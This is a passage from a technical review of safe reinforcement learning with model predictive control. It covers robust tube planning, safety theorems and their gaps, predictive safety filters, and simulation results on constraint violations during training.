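The algorithm reduces this number in two steps. It first stores only the error of each transition, which takes two numbers instead of six for a plant with two states and two inputs. It then keeps only the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the errors. Because E is convex, it contains every error if it contains these corners. Zanon and Gros prove that no smaller data set imposes the same constraint.

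To test whether a new error lies inside the hull, the algorithm writes it as a weighted sum of the stored corners, using nonnegative weights with the smallest possible total. The error is inside if that total is at most 1. For example, if past errors range from −0.04 to 0.03, an error of 0.045 needs a weight of 1.5 on the corner 0.03, so it lies outside and becomes a new corner.

The compression works only with a fixed model. If RL changed A or B, every past error would change by an amount that depends on the state and input at that step, so the algorithm would have to store every transition. Zanon and Gros allow such changes in principle but leave A and B fixed in their simulations. Even with a fixed model, the number of corners can grow without limit.

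The hull would be the least conservative planning set, but it usually has too many faces. E has only a few, so RL is used to choose where they should fit tightly. Classical set-membership methods look for the smallest set that covers the data, while RL may produce a larger set that fits better in the direction in which the task pushes the plant against a limit.

One cycle of the algorithm runs as follows:

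1. The planner solves its problem and applies the first input of the plan, or an exploratory input.
2. It observes the next state, computes the error and updates the hull.
3. The learner computes δ and proposes new controller parameters for which E still contains the hull and the planning cost remains convex.
4. The controller adopts the proposal only if the new planning problem has a solution, and then recomputes the tightened limits and the terminal set.

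To explore, the planner changes only its cost and keeps all its constraints, so each exploratory input comes with a complete safe plan. It draws a random vector q and adds to the cost either qᵀu₀, which pushes the first input u₀ in a random direction, or ρ‖u₀ − q‖, which pulls u₀ towards the random target q. If the largest safe input is 0.05 and ρ is large, a target of 0.4 gives an input of 0.05, and a target of −0.3 gives −0.3.

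### The premises of the safety theorem

Zanon and Gros bound the probability that the plant ever violates a limit, during learning or afterwards:

P(any violation) ≤ 1 − η(D).

Here D is the data, and η(D) is the probability, given D, that the planning set covers every transition the plant can make from any state with any input. (This η is unrelated to the side length η of the hypercube.) The plant's behavior either fits the set or does not, so η(D) is a degree of belief.

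The theorem first requires a correctly built robust planner. The first planning problem must have a solution, and the gain K must keep the plant in the terminal set for every error in E. Recursive feasibility then follows as before. The standard proof assumes fixed controller parameters. Step 4 of the algorithm extends it to changing parameters, so a new planner that has a solution when it takes over will continue to have one.

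Exploratory inputs must be computed by solving the modified planning problem. Because that problem has the same constraints as the original, a safe plan for the next step also exists after an exploratory input.

The theorem also assumes that learning converges, but this assumption matters only for performance, and the safety argument doesn't use it. Q-learning fits the function Q and does not directly minimise the cost on the real plant, so Zanon and Gros expect it to miss the best available controller parameters by some margin.

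The safety guarantee depends mostly on the remaining premise, that every new error lies inside the hull of the old ones. If this premise holds, E always contains the next error, the real state stays inside the tube, and no violation can occur.

Assuming only that the initial planning set covers all possible errors would not be enough, because learning can shrink the set until it no longer covers them. Suppose b is 1.2 in the example, and the engineer starts with E = [−0.25, 0.25], which covers every possible error. During a quiet period with inputs of up to 0.05, all errors stay within ±0.06, and the learner may shrink E to that interval. Then the target changes while the plant is at x = 0.3. The planner now allows inputs up to u = 0.64, since 0.3 + 0.64 + 0.06 = 1. With that input, the real plant moves to 1.068 + w, which exceeds the limit of 1 for every possible disturbance w. With the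 original set, the planner would have allowed inputs only up to u = 0.45, and the state could not have exceeded 0.89.

Every update in this case satisfies the algorithm's constraints, and the bound still formally holds because η for the shrunken set is close to zero. An engineer who trusts the original range for b can prevent the failure by forbidding updates that leave any of the errors corresponding to that range uncovered.

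The published proof has a related gap. It uses 1 − η(D) as an upper bound on the probability that any error leaves the hull, but η refers to the planning set, which may contain all errors even when the hull does not. For a fixed planning set, the bound on violations still holds, because a violation requires an error outside E.

### Why finite data cannot make η equal to 1

Two plants could behave identically, except that the second has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of an error ten times larger than any other. The second plant has a 99.9% chance of running for 1,000 steps without such an error, so data from those steps hardly help to tell the two apart. Over a million steps, the chance of at least one large error is 63%. A planning set that covers only the ordinary errors is therefore wrong for the second plant, though right for the first. Unless the engineer can rule out the second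 plant on other grounds, η stays below 1. Zanon and Gros describe this as a fundamental limitation of robust constraint satisfaction, not of their method in particular.

Ordinary errors also leave the hull. If one-dimensional errors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the next one falls outside the range of the previous n with probability 2/(n + 1), which is about 2% after 100 steps and 0.02% after 10,000. The expected number of new extremes is about nine between steps 100 and 10,000 and about nine more between steps 10,000 and one million, so the premise about the hull fails repeatedly in any long run.

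How much this matters depends on the error distribution. For uniform errors between −0.05 and 0.05, the hull after 100 steps is on average only 0.001 short of each bound, so later errors exceed it by very little. The planning set may also extend far enough past the hull to contain them. Neither protection helps against rare large errors, such as those in the second plant.

When an error falls outside E, the algorithm immediately moves the affected faces outward to include it. This tightens the limits in the plan, and the planning problem may then have no solution. Zanon and Gros therefore add slack to the state limits with an exact penalty, which leaves the plan unchanged whenever a plan without slack exists. The slack also helps with learning, because the derivatives in step 3 exist only if the active constraints are linearly independent, and giving each state constraint its own slack variable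 ensures that they are.

Slack keeps the controller running but does not undo the violation. Zanon and Gros expect safety to return quickly because the set adjusts at once, but in the example with b = 1.2, one bad step may not be enough to restore it. If w is zero when the plant jumps to 1.068, the error is 0.128, and E grows to include it. The next time the plant is at 0.3, the planner allows u = 0.572, and the state reaches 0.986 + w. If all disturbances are equally likely, the state still exceeds the limit 36% of the time.

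### Two simulations

Zanon and Gros first simulated a linear plant with a position and a velocity, both limited to between −1 and 1, and an input limited to between −10 and 10. The true errors filled an octagon, while the planning set had four sides. The planning horizon was 20 steps. The target position started at −1, moved to 1 at step 25 and returned to −1 after step 120, so it was always on a limit. RL adjusted only the planning set, over 200 steps and without exploration.

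RL first reshaped the rather conservative initial set to suit the lower target. After the target moved, the set did not change until step 34, when the tightened upper limit began to restrict the plan. RL then fitted the faces more closely to the errors that push the plant towards that limit. This reduced the tightening of the upper limit by about 0.019, roughly 1% of the permitted range. By the end, the hull had 28 faces, seven times as many as the planning set. In another run, RL also adjusted K, which enlarged the terminal set and improved performance further.

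The second plant was a nonlinear evaporator with limits on its pressure and product concentration. Steady operation is cheapest at a product concentration of 25, the lower limit, so any safety margin costs money. The incoming liquid's concentration, flow and temperature varied at random, as did the cooling water's temperature. The planner used a linear model and treated the nonlinearity as part of the error. Over 10,000 samples, RL adjusted M, K and the linear terms of the planning cost, and the parameters had stopped changing by the end. The planning set became larger overall but fitted one side of the errors better. Together with the new K, this moved the terminal set towards the cheapest operating point.

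Neither simulation includes a learner with a penalty on violations, so they cannot show whether the robust planner is safer or more costly than that alternative. Zanon and Gros report how the sets and margins changed, but do not give the number of violations or the amount of money saved in the evaporator. The linear plant is also a favorable case for the theorem because its errors do not depend on the state or input, so data from a quiet period are representative of the errors in a more active one. In the evaporator, as in the example with b = 1.2, data from a quiet period can miss those errors.

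### Changing the controller while the plant runs

Switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe, because the plant may be in a state from which the old planner has a safe plan and the new one does not. Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*, prove that a sequence of updates is safe if each one takes effect only when the new planning problem has a solution in the current state. The controller can try to solve both the old and new problems at every step and switch as soon as the new one has a solution. As before, the guarantee holds with the probability that the model covers all real transitions.

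The plant may never reach a state from which the updated planner has a solution, in which case learning stops. Gros and Zanon offer two remedies. With backtracking, the learner shortens the proposed update whenever the switch has failed for a set number of steps. A very short update hardly changes the region in which the planner has a solution, so the plant would have to stay in an ever thinner strip of states to keep blocking the switch. They prove that the probability of a permanent block vanishes, provided that the model covers the real transitions and every state of the plant is subject to some randomness. The other remedy allows only updates for which the new planner has a solution from every state the plant could reach in the next step, so the controller can change at every step.

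Gros and Zanon's first simulation has a single state s with s⁺ = 1.1s + 0.1u + w and an upper limit of 0.1. RL should raise a feedback gain from 2 to 11, but here a higher gain reduces the largest permitted input from 9 to 4.5. The planner works for states between −8.9 and 0.1 with the old gain, and between −4.4 and 0.1 with the new one. The plant starts at −8, outside the new region, so the controller can't switch gains immediately. With backtracking, the gain stays at 2 until the update is short enough and the state has moved closer to the new region. With the restricted update, the gain starts to rise at once, but this weakens the input while the plant still needs it, so the plant takes longer to arrive. Both versions reach the optimal gain.

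Frequent updates can also destabilize a plant even if every controller is stable by itself. Each stable planner has a Lyapunov function L(x), a quantity that falls until the plant is near its target. An update replaces this function by another one, whose value in the same state may be higher. Gros and Zanon add the remaining distance of the controller parameters φ from their final values φ*:

L(x) + ζ‖φ − φ*‖.

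Suppose each update reduces that distance to at most a fraction r < 1 of its previous value, and changing φ raises L by at most κ times the size of the change. If ζ is at least κ(1 + r)/(1 − r), progress in learning offsets any rise in L. With r = 0.9, ζ must be at least 19κ. Learning from noisy data meets the condition on r only approximately, and only after a large amount of data. A second theorem drops this condition and proves a weaker result, that the updates disturb the plant by a bounded amount and the effect fades as they become smaller.

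The other simulation used the two-state plant again, with a target outside the limits. L sometimes rose at an update and fell between updates, while the combined quantity fell throughout with ζ = 0.1. Backtracking never shortened or rejected an update, so this run tested the stability theorem but not the switching rule.

*Learning safety in model-based reinforcement learning using MPC and Gaussian processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2023) uses data from the plant to estimate which controller parameters lead to safe policies, rather than checking whether a set covers the prediction errors. It then restricts RL to parameters estimated to be safe with a chosen probability. This method needs only approximate knowledge of the plant, but its early safety estimates are based on few episodes.

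### How constraints bias what the learner measures

Policy-gradient methods avoid the main weakness of Q-learning because they adjust the controller parameters directly to reduce the cost on the real plant. They estimate how the cost depends on the input by comparing small deviations from the current policy. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) shows that hard constraints distort the statistics of these deviations.

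In the one-dimensional example, suppose the policy applies the largest safe input and each extra unit of input lowers the cost by 1, so the true slope is −1. A simple estimator draws deviations d between −0.05 and 0.05, multiplies each by the difference between observed and predicted cost, averages the products and divides by the variance of d. If the predicted cost is 0.05 too high, this error cancels out in the average because positive and negative deviations are equally common.

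Now the planner reduces every positive deviation to zero, because any positive deviation would break the limit. The average deviation becomes −0.0125, and the error in the predicted cost no longer cancels. The estimated slope is +0.25, which implies that more input raises the cost, so the learner needlessly moves the policy away from the limit. Safety is unaffected, but performance suffers where the robust planner is already conservative.

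Gros and Zanon correct both the exploration and the gradient estimate. They use the sensitivity of the planning problem to its parameters, along with interior-point methods, which replace a hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply as the plan approaches the limit.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single error set for all states and inputs is too wide in some places and, after a quiet period, too narrow in others. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause, 2018) lets the bound vary with the state and input. It models the error of a rough prior model with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and a standard deviation for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near past data and grows farther from them. In the example with b = 1.2, the planner would therefore not apply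 the narrow bounds from inputs of 0.05 to an input of 0.64.

The planner takes an interval of β standard deviations around each prediction. It uses these intervals to compute an ellipsoid containing every state the plant could reach in one step, then another containing every state reachable from the first, and so on along the plan. Every ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last must lie in a terminal set where a known backup controller is safe. If the planner finds no new plan at some step, the system carries out the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup controller. The system therefore always has an input to apply without adding slack to the constraints.

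With probability at least 1 − δ₀, where the engineer chooses δ₀, the plant never violates its limits. This guarantee requires the true error function to be smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process, with a known bound on a norm that measures the function's complexity. β depends on this bound. Finite data still cannot prove that the bound is right, and a sudden jump in the plant's behavior in a region without data would violate it. The ellipsoids also grow from step to step, partly because each contains states that the plant cannot reach, so long plans can become too conservative to be useful.

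Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) combine tube-based MPC with an ensemble of separately trained models. The planner corrects a learning agent's actions, and the only prior knowledge the method needs is recorded data from a safe controller. Gronauer and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than with comparable RL methods. Their stated aim is to keep violations to a minimum, which is weaker than the guarantee of Koller and colleagues.

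### Safety filters

Zanon and Gros's exploration step pulls the first input towards a random target while keeping the plan safe. If an independent learner's proposal replaces the random target, the step becomes a predictive safety filter, the design that Wabersich and Zeilinger extended with slack. Of the inputs that begin a complete safe plan, the filter applies the one closest to the proposal. At x = 0.8, the example's parametric tube would reduce a proposal of 0.4 to 0.125 and leave a proposal of −0.3 unchanged.

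*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) develops this arrangement for nonlinear plants with a statistical model. The learner can be any RL algorithm, including one with no safety mechanism of its own, and a human driver can even take its place. This flexibility is the main practical advantage over the method of Zanon and Gros, which requires the policy itself to be a planning problem. The drawback is that the filter must solve an optimization problem at every step.

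A filter can also do its planning in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) argues that online planning is often too slow for machines with fast control loops. Its method uses a model of the plant and offline MPC computations to find all combinations of state and input from which the plant can stay within its limits. During and after training, the filter only has to project each proposed input onto this set. In a test on a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom, the learner explored successfully and its policy converged.

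This approach works better for machines with few states and inputs. A grid with 100 values for each state and input has a million points for a machine with two states and one input, but 10³² for a drone with 12 states and four inputs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* uses online planning to avoid offline computations that grow exponentially with the number of states. Either version of the filter is only as reliable as its model. Yang and colleagues add that most existing filters rely on people to design the constraints that define the safe region.

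A filter that lets every safe input through does not reduce performance in principle, because it would never alter the best safe policy. Real filters also block some safe inputs. With b = 0.9, the filter in the example limits inputs to 0.125, although inputs up to 0.167 are safe. No amount of RL behind the filter can recover the difference, because that requires better knowledge of b.

The filter can also make learning harder. In the example, proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 both become 0.125 and have the same effect on the plant, so the learner cannot tell which is better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways to train with a filter:

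- The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. It then estimates the value of its proposals, and this value is flat above 0.125.
- The learner can treat the filter as part of its policy and differentiate through it. The derivative of the filtered input is exactly zero above 0.125, so the gradient gives no reason to change such a proposal.

In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. One of the remedies they studied is a penalty that helps the learner in this case. For example, if the penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and the applied input, a proposal of 0.9 is penalized more than one of 0.2, so the learner again has a direction in which to adjust its proposals. With suitable remedies, training with the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments. The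 penalty only guides learning, and the filter still enforces the limit.

Another approach uses a model to penalize predicted violations without blocking any input. In *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026) simulate a short stretch of the future during training and penalize the policy for violations the model predicts. This addresses the objection that a penalty comes only after the damage. On a simulated helicopter with one degree of freedom and strict pitch limits, the method substantially reduced violations but did not rule them out.

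The learner needs no filter if every option open to it is safe. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), RL chooses at each step among a finite number of feedback laws that share one Lyapunov function. In the example with b = 1 and no disturbance, u = −0.5x halves the distance from zero and u = −x reduces it to zero, so a plant that starts within its limits stays there under any sequence of the two. The learner can therefore explore at random without a projection that distorts its data, but it can apply only inputs that one of the laws produces. The proof covers only the nominal model, and the evidence on wind, model errors, sensor noise and delays comes from simulations of a hovering quadcopter.

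## Simulations of each approach on its own

A robust controller must finish planning before the next input is due, and the margins it keeps reduce performance. Simulations have measured both the planning time and the performance loss. For controllers that penalize violations, the key figure is how often the plant exceeds its limits while the controller is still learning.

### The size of the planning problem

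In 2019, Köhler and colleagues compared several ways to compute a tube for their mass on a damped spring. The spring constant lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the damping between 0.1 and 0.3. The position must stay between −0.1 and 1.1, and the controller moves the mass back and forth between 0 and 1. They computed how wide each tube becomes by the end of one planned 14-step trajectory. A tube of size 1 would fill all the room between the target and the nearest limit.

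| Method | Variables | Inequalities | Tube size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal MPC | 14 | 84 | No tube |
| Simplified tube | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| Tube of Köhler and colleagues | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Tube with separately moving faces | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Homothetic tube | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |

These figures are problem sizes, not solve times. Köhler and colleagues give a timing only for the learning, where updating the parameter set adds about 2% to the computation and clearly improves target tracking.

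Most of the 1,092 inequalities account for the parametric uncertainty. There are N·r·2^p of these, so a plan of N = 20 steps, a polytope with r = 6 faces and p = 3 unknown parameters would give 20 · 6 · 8 = 960. A fourth unknown parameter would double this to 1,920.

The simplified tube avoids the factor 2^p by assuming that the prediction error grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, instead of checking every corner of the parameter set. It can be used here because the unknown spring and damping constants do not change the effect of the input. It needs only 14 · 18 = 252 extra inequalities, but the bound is crude. With the mass at position 1, it adds at least 0.36 to the tube at every step, whereas checking the corners adds 0.15. The tube reaches a size of 2.48, far more than the available room, so the controller would have to reject this plan.

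Köhler and colleagues stress that such trade-offs depend heavily on the problem. In their example, most of the uncertainty comes from the parameters, which is why treating them crudely does so much damage. If most of it came from gusts instead, the simplified tube would lose less.

### Shorter plans through a learned terminal set

A robust plan must be long enough to reach its terminal set, so a small terminal set makes every planning problem larger. In *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025) enlarge this set with data from earlier attempts at the same task.

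The controller of Petrenz and colleagues starts with one known safe plan. It then stores the sections of every tube it predicts, each with its center, its size, the worst-case cost of continuing from there and an input that leads safely onwards. Because the plant is linear and the limits are convex, a weighted average of stored sections is also safe when their inputs are averaged with the same weights. A new plan may therefore end in any section that fits inside such an average, with the averaged costs as its terminal cost. They prove that the planning problem remains solvable and that the plant stays within its limits, under the same kind of assumptions as Köhler and colleagues.

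This test of the method used the same spring, now starting at position 4, and was repeated 20 times. The older scheme must plan at least 22 steps ahead to find any solution, and here it used 25. For comparison, an ideal controller that knows the plant parameters and plans over an infinite horizon, but still guards against the disturbance, has a computed cost of 135.

| Controller | Steps in the plan | Average computation time | Cost in the last repetition | Excess over 135 |
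|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scheme | 25 | 11.9 s | 159 | 18% |
| Learned terminal set | 18 | 8.0 s | 139 | 3% |
| Learned terminal set | 12 | 3.6 s | 140 | 4% |
| Learned terminal set | 8 | 1.8 s | 149 | 10% |
| Learned terminal set | 6 | 1.3 s | 161 | 19% |

With 12 steps, the new controller removes about four-fifths of the excess cost in less than a third of the time. Both controllers shrink their parameter sets from one repetition to the next, so this gain comes mainly from how the new controller handles the end of the plan rather than from better knowledge of the spring. Conservatism therefore comes from the terminal set as well as the tube. A controller that must steer into a small, distant terminal set performs worse even if it knows the plant well.

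It is unclear from the table whether the times are for a single planning problem or a whole run. If they are for a single problem, even the shortest time, 1.3 seconds, is 13 times the sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, so none of these controllers could run in real time in this implementation.

The method also needs a task that repeats from the same starting point, and its memory use grows with each run. A 50-step run with a 12-step plan stores 600 sections, each of which adds a variable to the next planning problem, so Petrenz and colleagues recommend keeping only the promising ones. In their comparison, the disturbance was a constant 0.1, half of what the controller is designed to handle, so every repetition had the same conditions.

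### Planning for what the controller will learn

The schemes described so far learn from data but plan as if they will learn nothing more. If b is currently known to lie in [0.8, 1.2], the controller plans every step for that whole range, although it will have seen several more transitions by the later steps. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) includes this future learning in the plan.

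The running example shows why this can be safe. Suppose the plan starts at x = −0.5 with u = 0.8. Whatever the disturbance is, the next measurement will determine b to within ±0.05/0.8 = ±0.0625. The location of the new interval can't be predicted, but its width will be at most 0.125. The controller can therefore plan a feedback rule for the later steps that responds to the new estimate and guards only against the remaining error.

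A gust that pushes the plant also distorts the estimate of b. A planner that treats these errors as independent counts the same gust twice. Srinivasan and colleagues write both errors in terms of the original disturbance, so they can partly cancel, which further narrows the tube.

The first test used a simulated car that drives around an obstacle while two plant parameters are unknown. The volume of the position tube falls to 18% of what a planner without learning needs if the parameters act through the same channels as the controls, but only to 53% if they push the car in directions the controls cannot directly oppose.

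A planner that predicts its own learning can also look for informative trajectories. In another simulation, a drone with 12 states flies through unknown wind, and the random part of the disturbance weakens with altitude. When the planner's objective includes a term that rewards information, the drone climbs into the calmer air, where it can measure the steady wind more precisely. The term typically reduces the volume of the parameter set to about a fiftieth, and the drone's average final distance from its goal falls from 3.4 cm to 1.2 cm. The reward for excitation that Lu and colleagues tested on a linear plant had a much smaller effect. However, the drone's environment favors this approach, because it contains a region where learning is easy and where the drone can fly with little loss of performance.

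Srinivasan and colleagues measured solve times for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with its mass as the only unknown. Each plan covered 10 steps of 0.05 seconds. Their solver, which splits the work across a graphics processor, took a median of 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 188 for an adaptive method with disturbance feedback and 887 for one based on contraction metrics. Only their solver met the 50-millisecond limit. It also used roughly a third of the control effort of either of the other methods. But the mass was uncertain by only 1% in each direction, and the simulations ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop card that a small drone could not carry.

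The largest test used a four-legged robot with 61 states, 12 inputs and 8 joints with unknown damping. Computing a 14-step plan took a median of 16 milliseconds, half of the 32 available. A tube in the style of Köhler and colleagues would be impractical at this size. A bounded polytope in 61 dimensions has at least 62 faces, so with eight parameters the tube would need at least 14 · 62 · 2⁸ = 222,208 inequalities.

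Srinivasan and colleagues use an identity to avoid checking every corner. If each zᵢ can be anything between −1 and 1, the largest value of a₁z₁ + … + a₈z₈ is |a₁| + … + |a₈|. The planner can thus find the worst case from eight terms instead of 256 corners. This makes real-time robust planning possible for a machine with many unknown parameters, although the counts from 2019 suggested otherwise. However, the proof of recursive feasibility requires a terminal set and a backup controller, which the basic planning problem does not contain.

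### Violations during training

When learners are penalized for violations, counting violations only at the end of training can miss most of them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei addressed this in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the benchmark reports both the cost over all of training and the final cost. The constrained learners had a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Lagrangian learners finished near this limit and earned less reward than learners without a limit.

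A limit of 25 means that 2.5% of all steps may be unsafe. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a learner that exactly met the limit in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps. That is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a machine that breaks when it hits something.

More recent work puts a planner with soft constraints inside the learner. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a linear plant with two states, both limited to between −3 and 3, and normally distributed disturbances. The controller knows the plant's equations. It plans a single step ahead, draws 32 possible disturbances and tries to satisfy for each of them a barrier condition of the form

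h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x),

where h is the distance to a limit. With γ = 0.7, a plant at distance 1 from its limit may come no closer than 0.3 in the next step. With γ = 1 only the limit itself remains. Q-learning adjusts γ for each limit, along with a small neural network that estimates the cost after the first step. Slack has a price of 1,000 per unit, averaged over the 32 samples. The learner pays the same price for every unit by which the real state exceeds a limit.

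Airaldi and colleagues trained ten agents separately, each for 1,000 episodes of 30 steps. Violations occurred during training at a rate of 0.094%. They do not state the unit, but if this is a share of time steps, it amounts to about 28 unsafe steps per agent. They then compared the trained controller with one that plans 12 steps ahead and does not learn. The violation rate was 0.084% for the trained controller and 0.1% for the other, a difference within the variation between trials. Costs were also similar, but the trained controller needed almost a hundred times less computation.

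Learning thus made the controller more efficient but not noticeably safer. The violation rate hardly changed because the planner already had a model of the plant, the limits and the distribution of the disturbances in the first episode. This prior information probably also explains most of the difference from the 2.5% allowed in Safety Gym, where the learners had to discover the hazards by running into them.

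The measured rate is also far lower than the theory guarantees. For the version without slack, Airaldi and colleagues bound the probability that a plan breaks its barrier condition. With two inputs and a one-step plan, 32 samples ensure with 99% confidence only that this probability is at most about 19%. Their simplest formula requires about 13,000 samples to lower this bound to 0.1%. The measured rate is lower because the plant spends most of its time far from its limits, and because breaking the barrier condition does not always mean breaking a limit. The low rate therefore depends on this plant and task, and might not hold for another task.

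Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, use a similar controller to steer a point mass around obstacles. Its model of the plant is also exact, and there are no disturbances. The learner is penalized for slack in the plan rather than for violations on the plant, so the penalty comes before any collision and can come without one. If the barrier condition requires a value of at least 0.5 and the plan reaches 0.3, the slack is 0.2, although the mass is still clear of the obstacle.

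In the task with one fixed obstacle, the untrained controller plans only one step ahead. It steers the mass straight to the edge of the obstacle and then slides it along the edge. After training, it steers around the obstacle early, and the total cost falls by about two-thirds. A harder task adds two moving obstacles that go back and forth. The untrained controller plans six steps ahead in this task but still collides with a moving obstacle at steps 16 and 17, even though the penalty on slack in its plan is 20⁷, more than a billion. A higher penalty would hardly have helped, because by then the mass was probably moving too fast to satisfy the barrier condition with the acceleration it had, in which case any plan needs slack. After training, the controller slows the mass down earlier and passes safely.

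| Study and task | Episodes | Violations in training | Violations after training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airaldi and colleagues, noisy linear plant | 1,000 for each of 10 agents | 0.094% | 0.08% to 0.1% | Similar to a 12-step planner |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues, fixed obstacle, adjustable decay rate | Not stated | Not counted | None in the trajectory shown | 21,712 before training, 7,156 after |
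| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues, fixed obstacle, neural network | Not stated | Not counted | None in the trajectory shown | 21,892 before training, 6,627 after |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues, moving obstacles, neural network | Not stated | Not counted, collision before training | None in the trajectory shown | 15,194 after |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues, moving obstacles, recurrent network | About 170 fewer than the other network | Not counted | None in the trajectory shown | 14,026 after |

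The recurrent network in the last row carries information from one step of the plan to the next, which may help it anticipate moving obstacles. It learned faster and drove closer to the obstacles. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues say their methods improve performance while ensuring safety, but they show only the trajectories before and after training. Their experiment supports the claim about performance, but the only result they report on safety during learning is a collision at the start.

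### Soft in training, hard in use

Airaldi and colleagues argue that a learning agent benefits from occasional constraint violations, because the penalties teach it to tell safe behavior from unsafe behavior. This reason for allowing violations disappears after training, so a designer might train with soft constraints and make them hard once the controller goes into service. This appears to let the agent learn from violations while still protecting the machine in service.

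The protection depends on the model in the hard constraints. In the one-dimensional example with the wrong guess b = 1, an exact penalty and a hard constraint give the same input at x = 0.8, and the real plant exceeds its limit 30% of the time with either. Replacing the penalty with a hard constraint matters only in states where the plan needed slack, and there the hard problem has no solution.

Making the constraints hard helps if the penalty on slack was too low, but a higher penalty would have the same effect without the risk of leaving the optimization problem with no solution. Hard constraints also would not remove the weakness that *GP–RL–MPC* (November 2026) acknowledges in its own soft constraints, because the nominal predictions would stay the same.

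Hard constraints on an imperfect model can protect the real plant if they include a margin for the model's errors. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large this margin must be. Their learner starts without a model of the plant or a map of the obstacles. A simulated laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the learner can detect an obstacle without hitting it. The learner uses these labels to train a barrier function h that is positive in safe states, and uses observed transitions to train a set of networks that predict the mean and spread of the next state.

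The planner requires that the predicted h not fall by more than 5% per step. For the same to hold on the real plant, the plan must exceed this requirement by at least

L·(ε_μ + ε_q),

where L limits how steeply h can change, ε_μ is the largest error in the predicted mean, and ε_q is the largest amount by which the model understates the spread. In the one-dimensional example, with h = 1 − x and L = 1, the nominal model predicts a mean of 1 for u = 0.2 where the true mean is 0.98. It also ignores a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.029. The margin would have to be about 0.049. To choose it, the designer needs to know how wrong the model can be, which is the same kind of prior knowledge that robust MPC requires.

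Even with a sufficient margin, the condition limits only the expected value of h. Kaypak and colleagues use it to derive a bound on the probability that the plant leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. Their simulated two-wheeled robot takes 50 steps per second, and h ranges from −1 to 1. If the robot starts at h = 0.5, their formula and noise levels give a bound of less than one in a billion for the next 25 steps. The bound rises above 80% after 100 steps, or two seconds, and is practically 100% for a full episode of 1,000 steps. It rises because the condition allows the expected value of h to fall by 5% per step, which may leave only 0.6% of the starting value after 100 steps. The robot may well be much safer than the bound suggests, but the guarantee is useful only over short periods.

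A controller with hard constraints also needs a fallback for when no plan satisfies them. Kaypak and colleagues' controller restarts its search up to five times. If that fails, it drops both the barrier constraints and its task, and searches for the inputs with the largest predicted safety margin. So when the planner can't meet the constraints, which is when safety matters most, the controller treats safety as an objective, as a soft-constrained controller does.

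### Simulated plants that obey the assumptions

In nearly all of these simulations, the plant fits the controller's assumptions. Köhler and colleagues simulate a spring whose true constants lie at a corner of the assumed range, which is demanding but still within it. Petrenz and colleagues use the same constants with a disturbance well below its bound. Airaldi and colleagues' planner draws its samples from the same distribution that disturbs the plant, and in their obstacle task the model matches the plant exactly. Zanon and Gros use bounded errors that a planning set could cover.

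If a simulation meets the theorem's assumptions, the theorem already guarantees that a robust controller will have no violations. The simulation can still reveal a programming mistake or a solver that stops too early, and it measures how conservative the controller is, which the theorem does not. But it provides no evidence that the bounds would be right for a real machine, because the same person wrote both the controller's bounds and the simulated plant.

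Srinivasan and colleagues tested what happens when this agreement fails. Their planner approximates the car's curved motion with linear equations and normally adds a bound on the resulting error. With this bound, the car stayed inside its predicted tube at every step of every run. When they removed the bound for the case in which the controls cannot directly oppose the unknown parameters, the car stayed inside the tube at 99.7% of steps under random disturbances and at 97.8% under disturbances chosen to be as harmful as possible. Random tests therefore understated how often the car could leave the tube by a factor of about seven. Once the car leaves the tube, it is no longer guaranteed to avoid the obstacle, though it may still do so.

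In the simulation of the four-legged robot, the model errors were deliberately larger than the controller assumed. The robot had to walk past an obstacle for 500 steps, about 16 seconds. With learning, it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while the same kind of planner without learning remained stable in only 24. Learning thus helped considerably even where the proof no longer held. With only 40 runs, however, two failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 17%.

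The way the controller learns may have contributed to this result. With set-membership estimation, a single unexpectedly large error can permanently exclude the true parameter value. Srinivasan and colleagues instead move the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement, so a later measurement can correct an earlier mistake. Set-membership estimation was more precise on the drone with unknown mass, where the assumptions held. With the same planner, it shrank the parameter interval to less than a hundredth of its initial width, compared with about a twentieth for the gradual update.

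## Hard and soft constraints compared on the same plant

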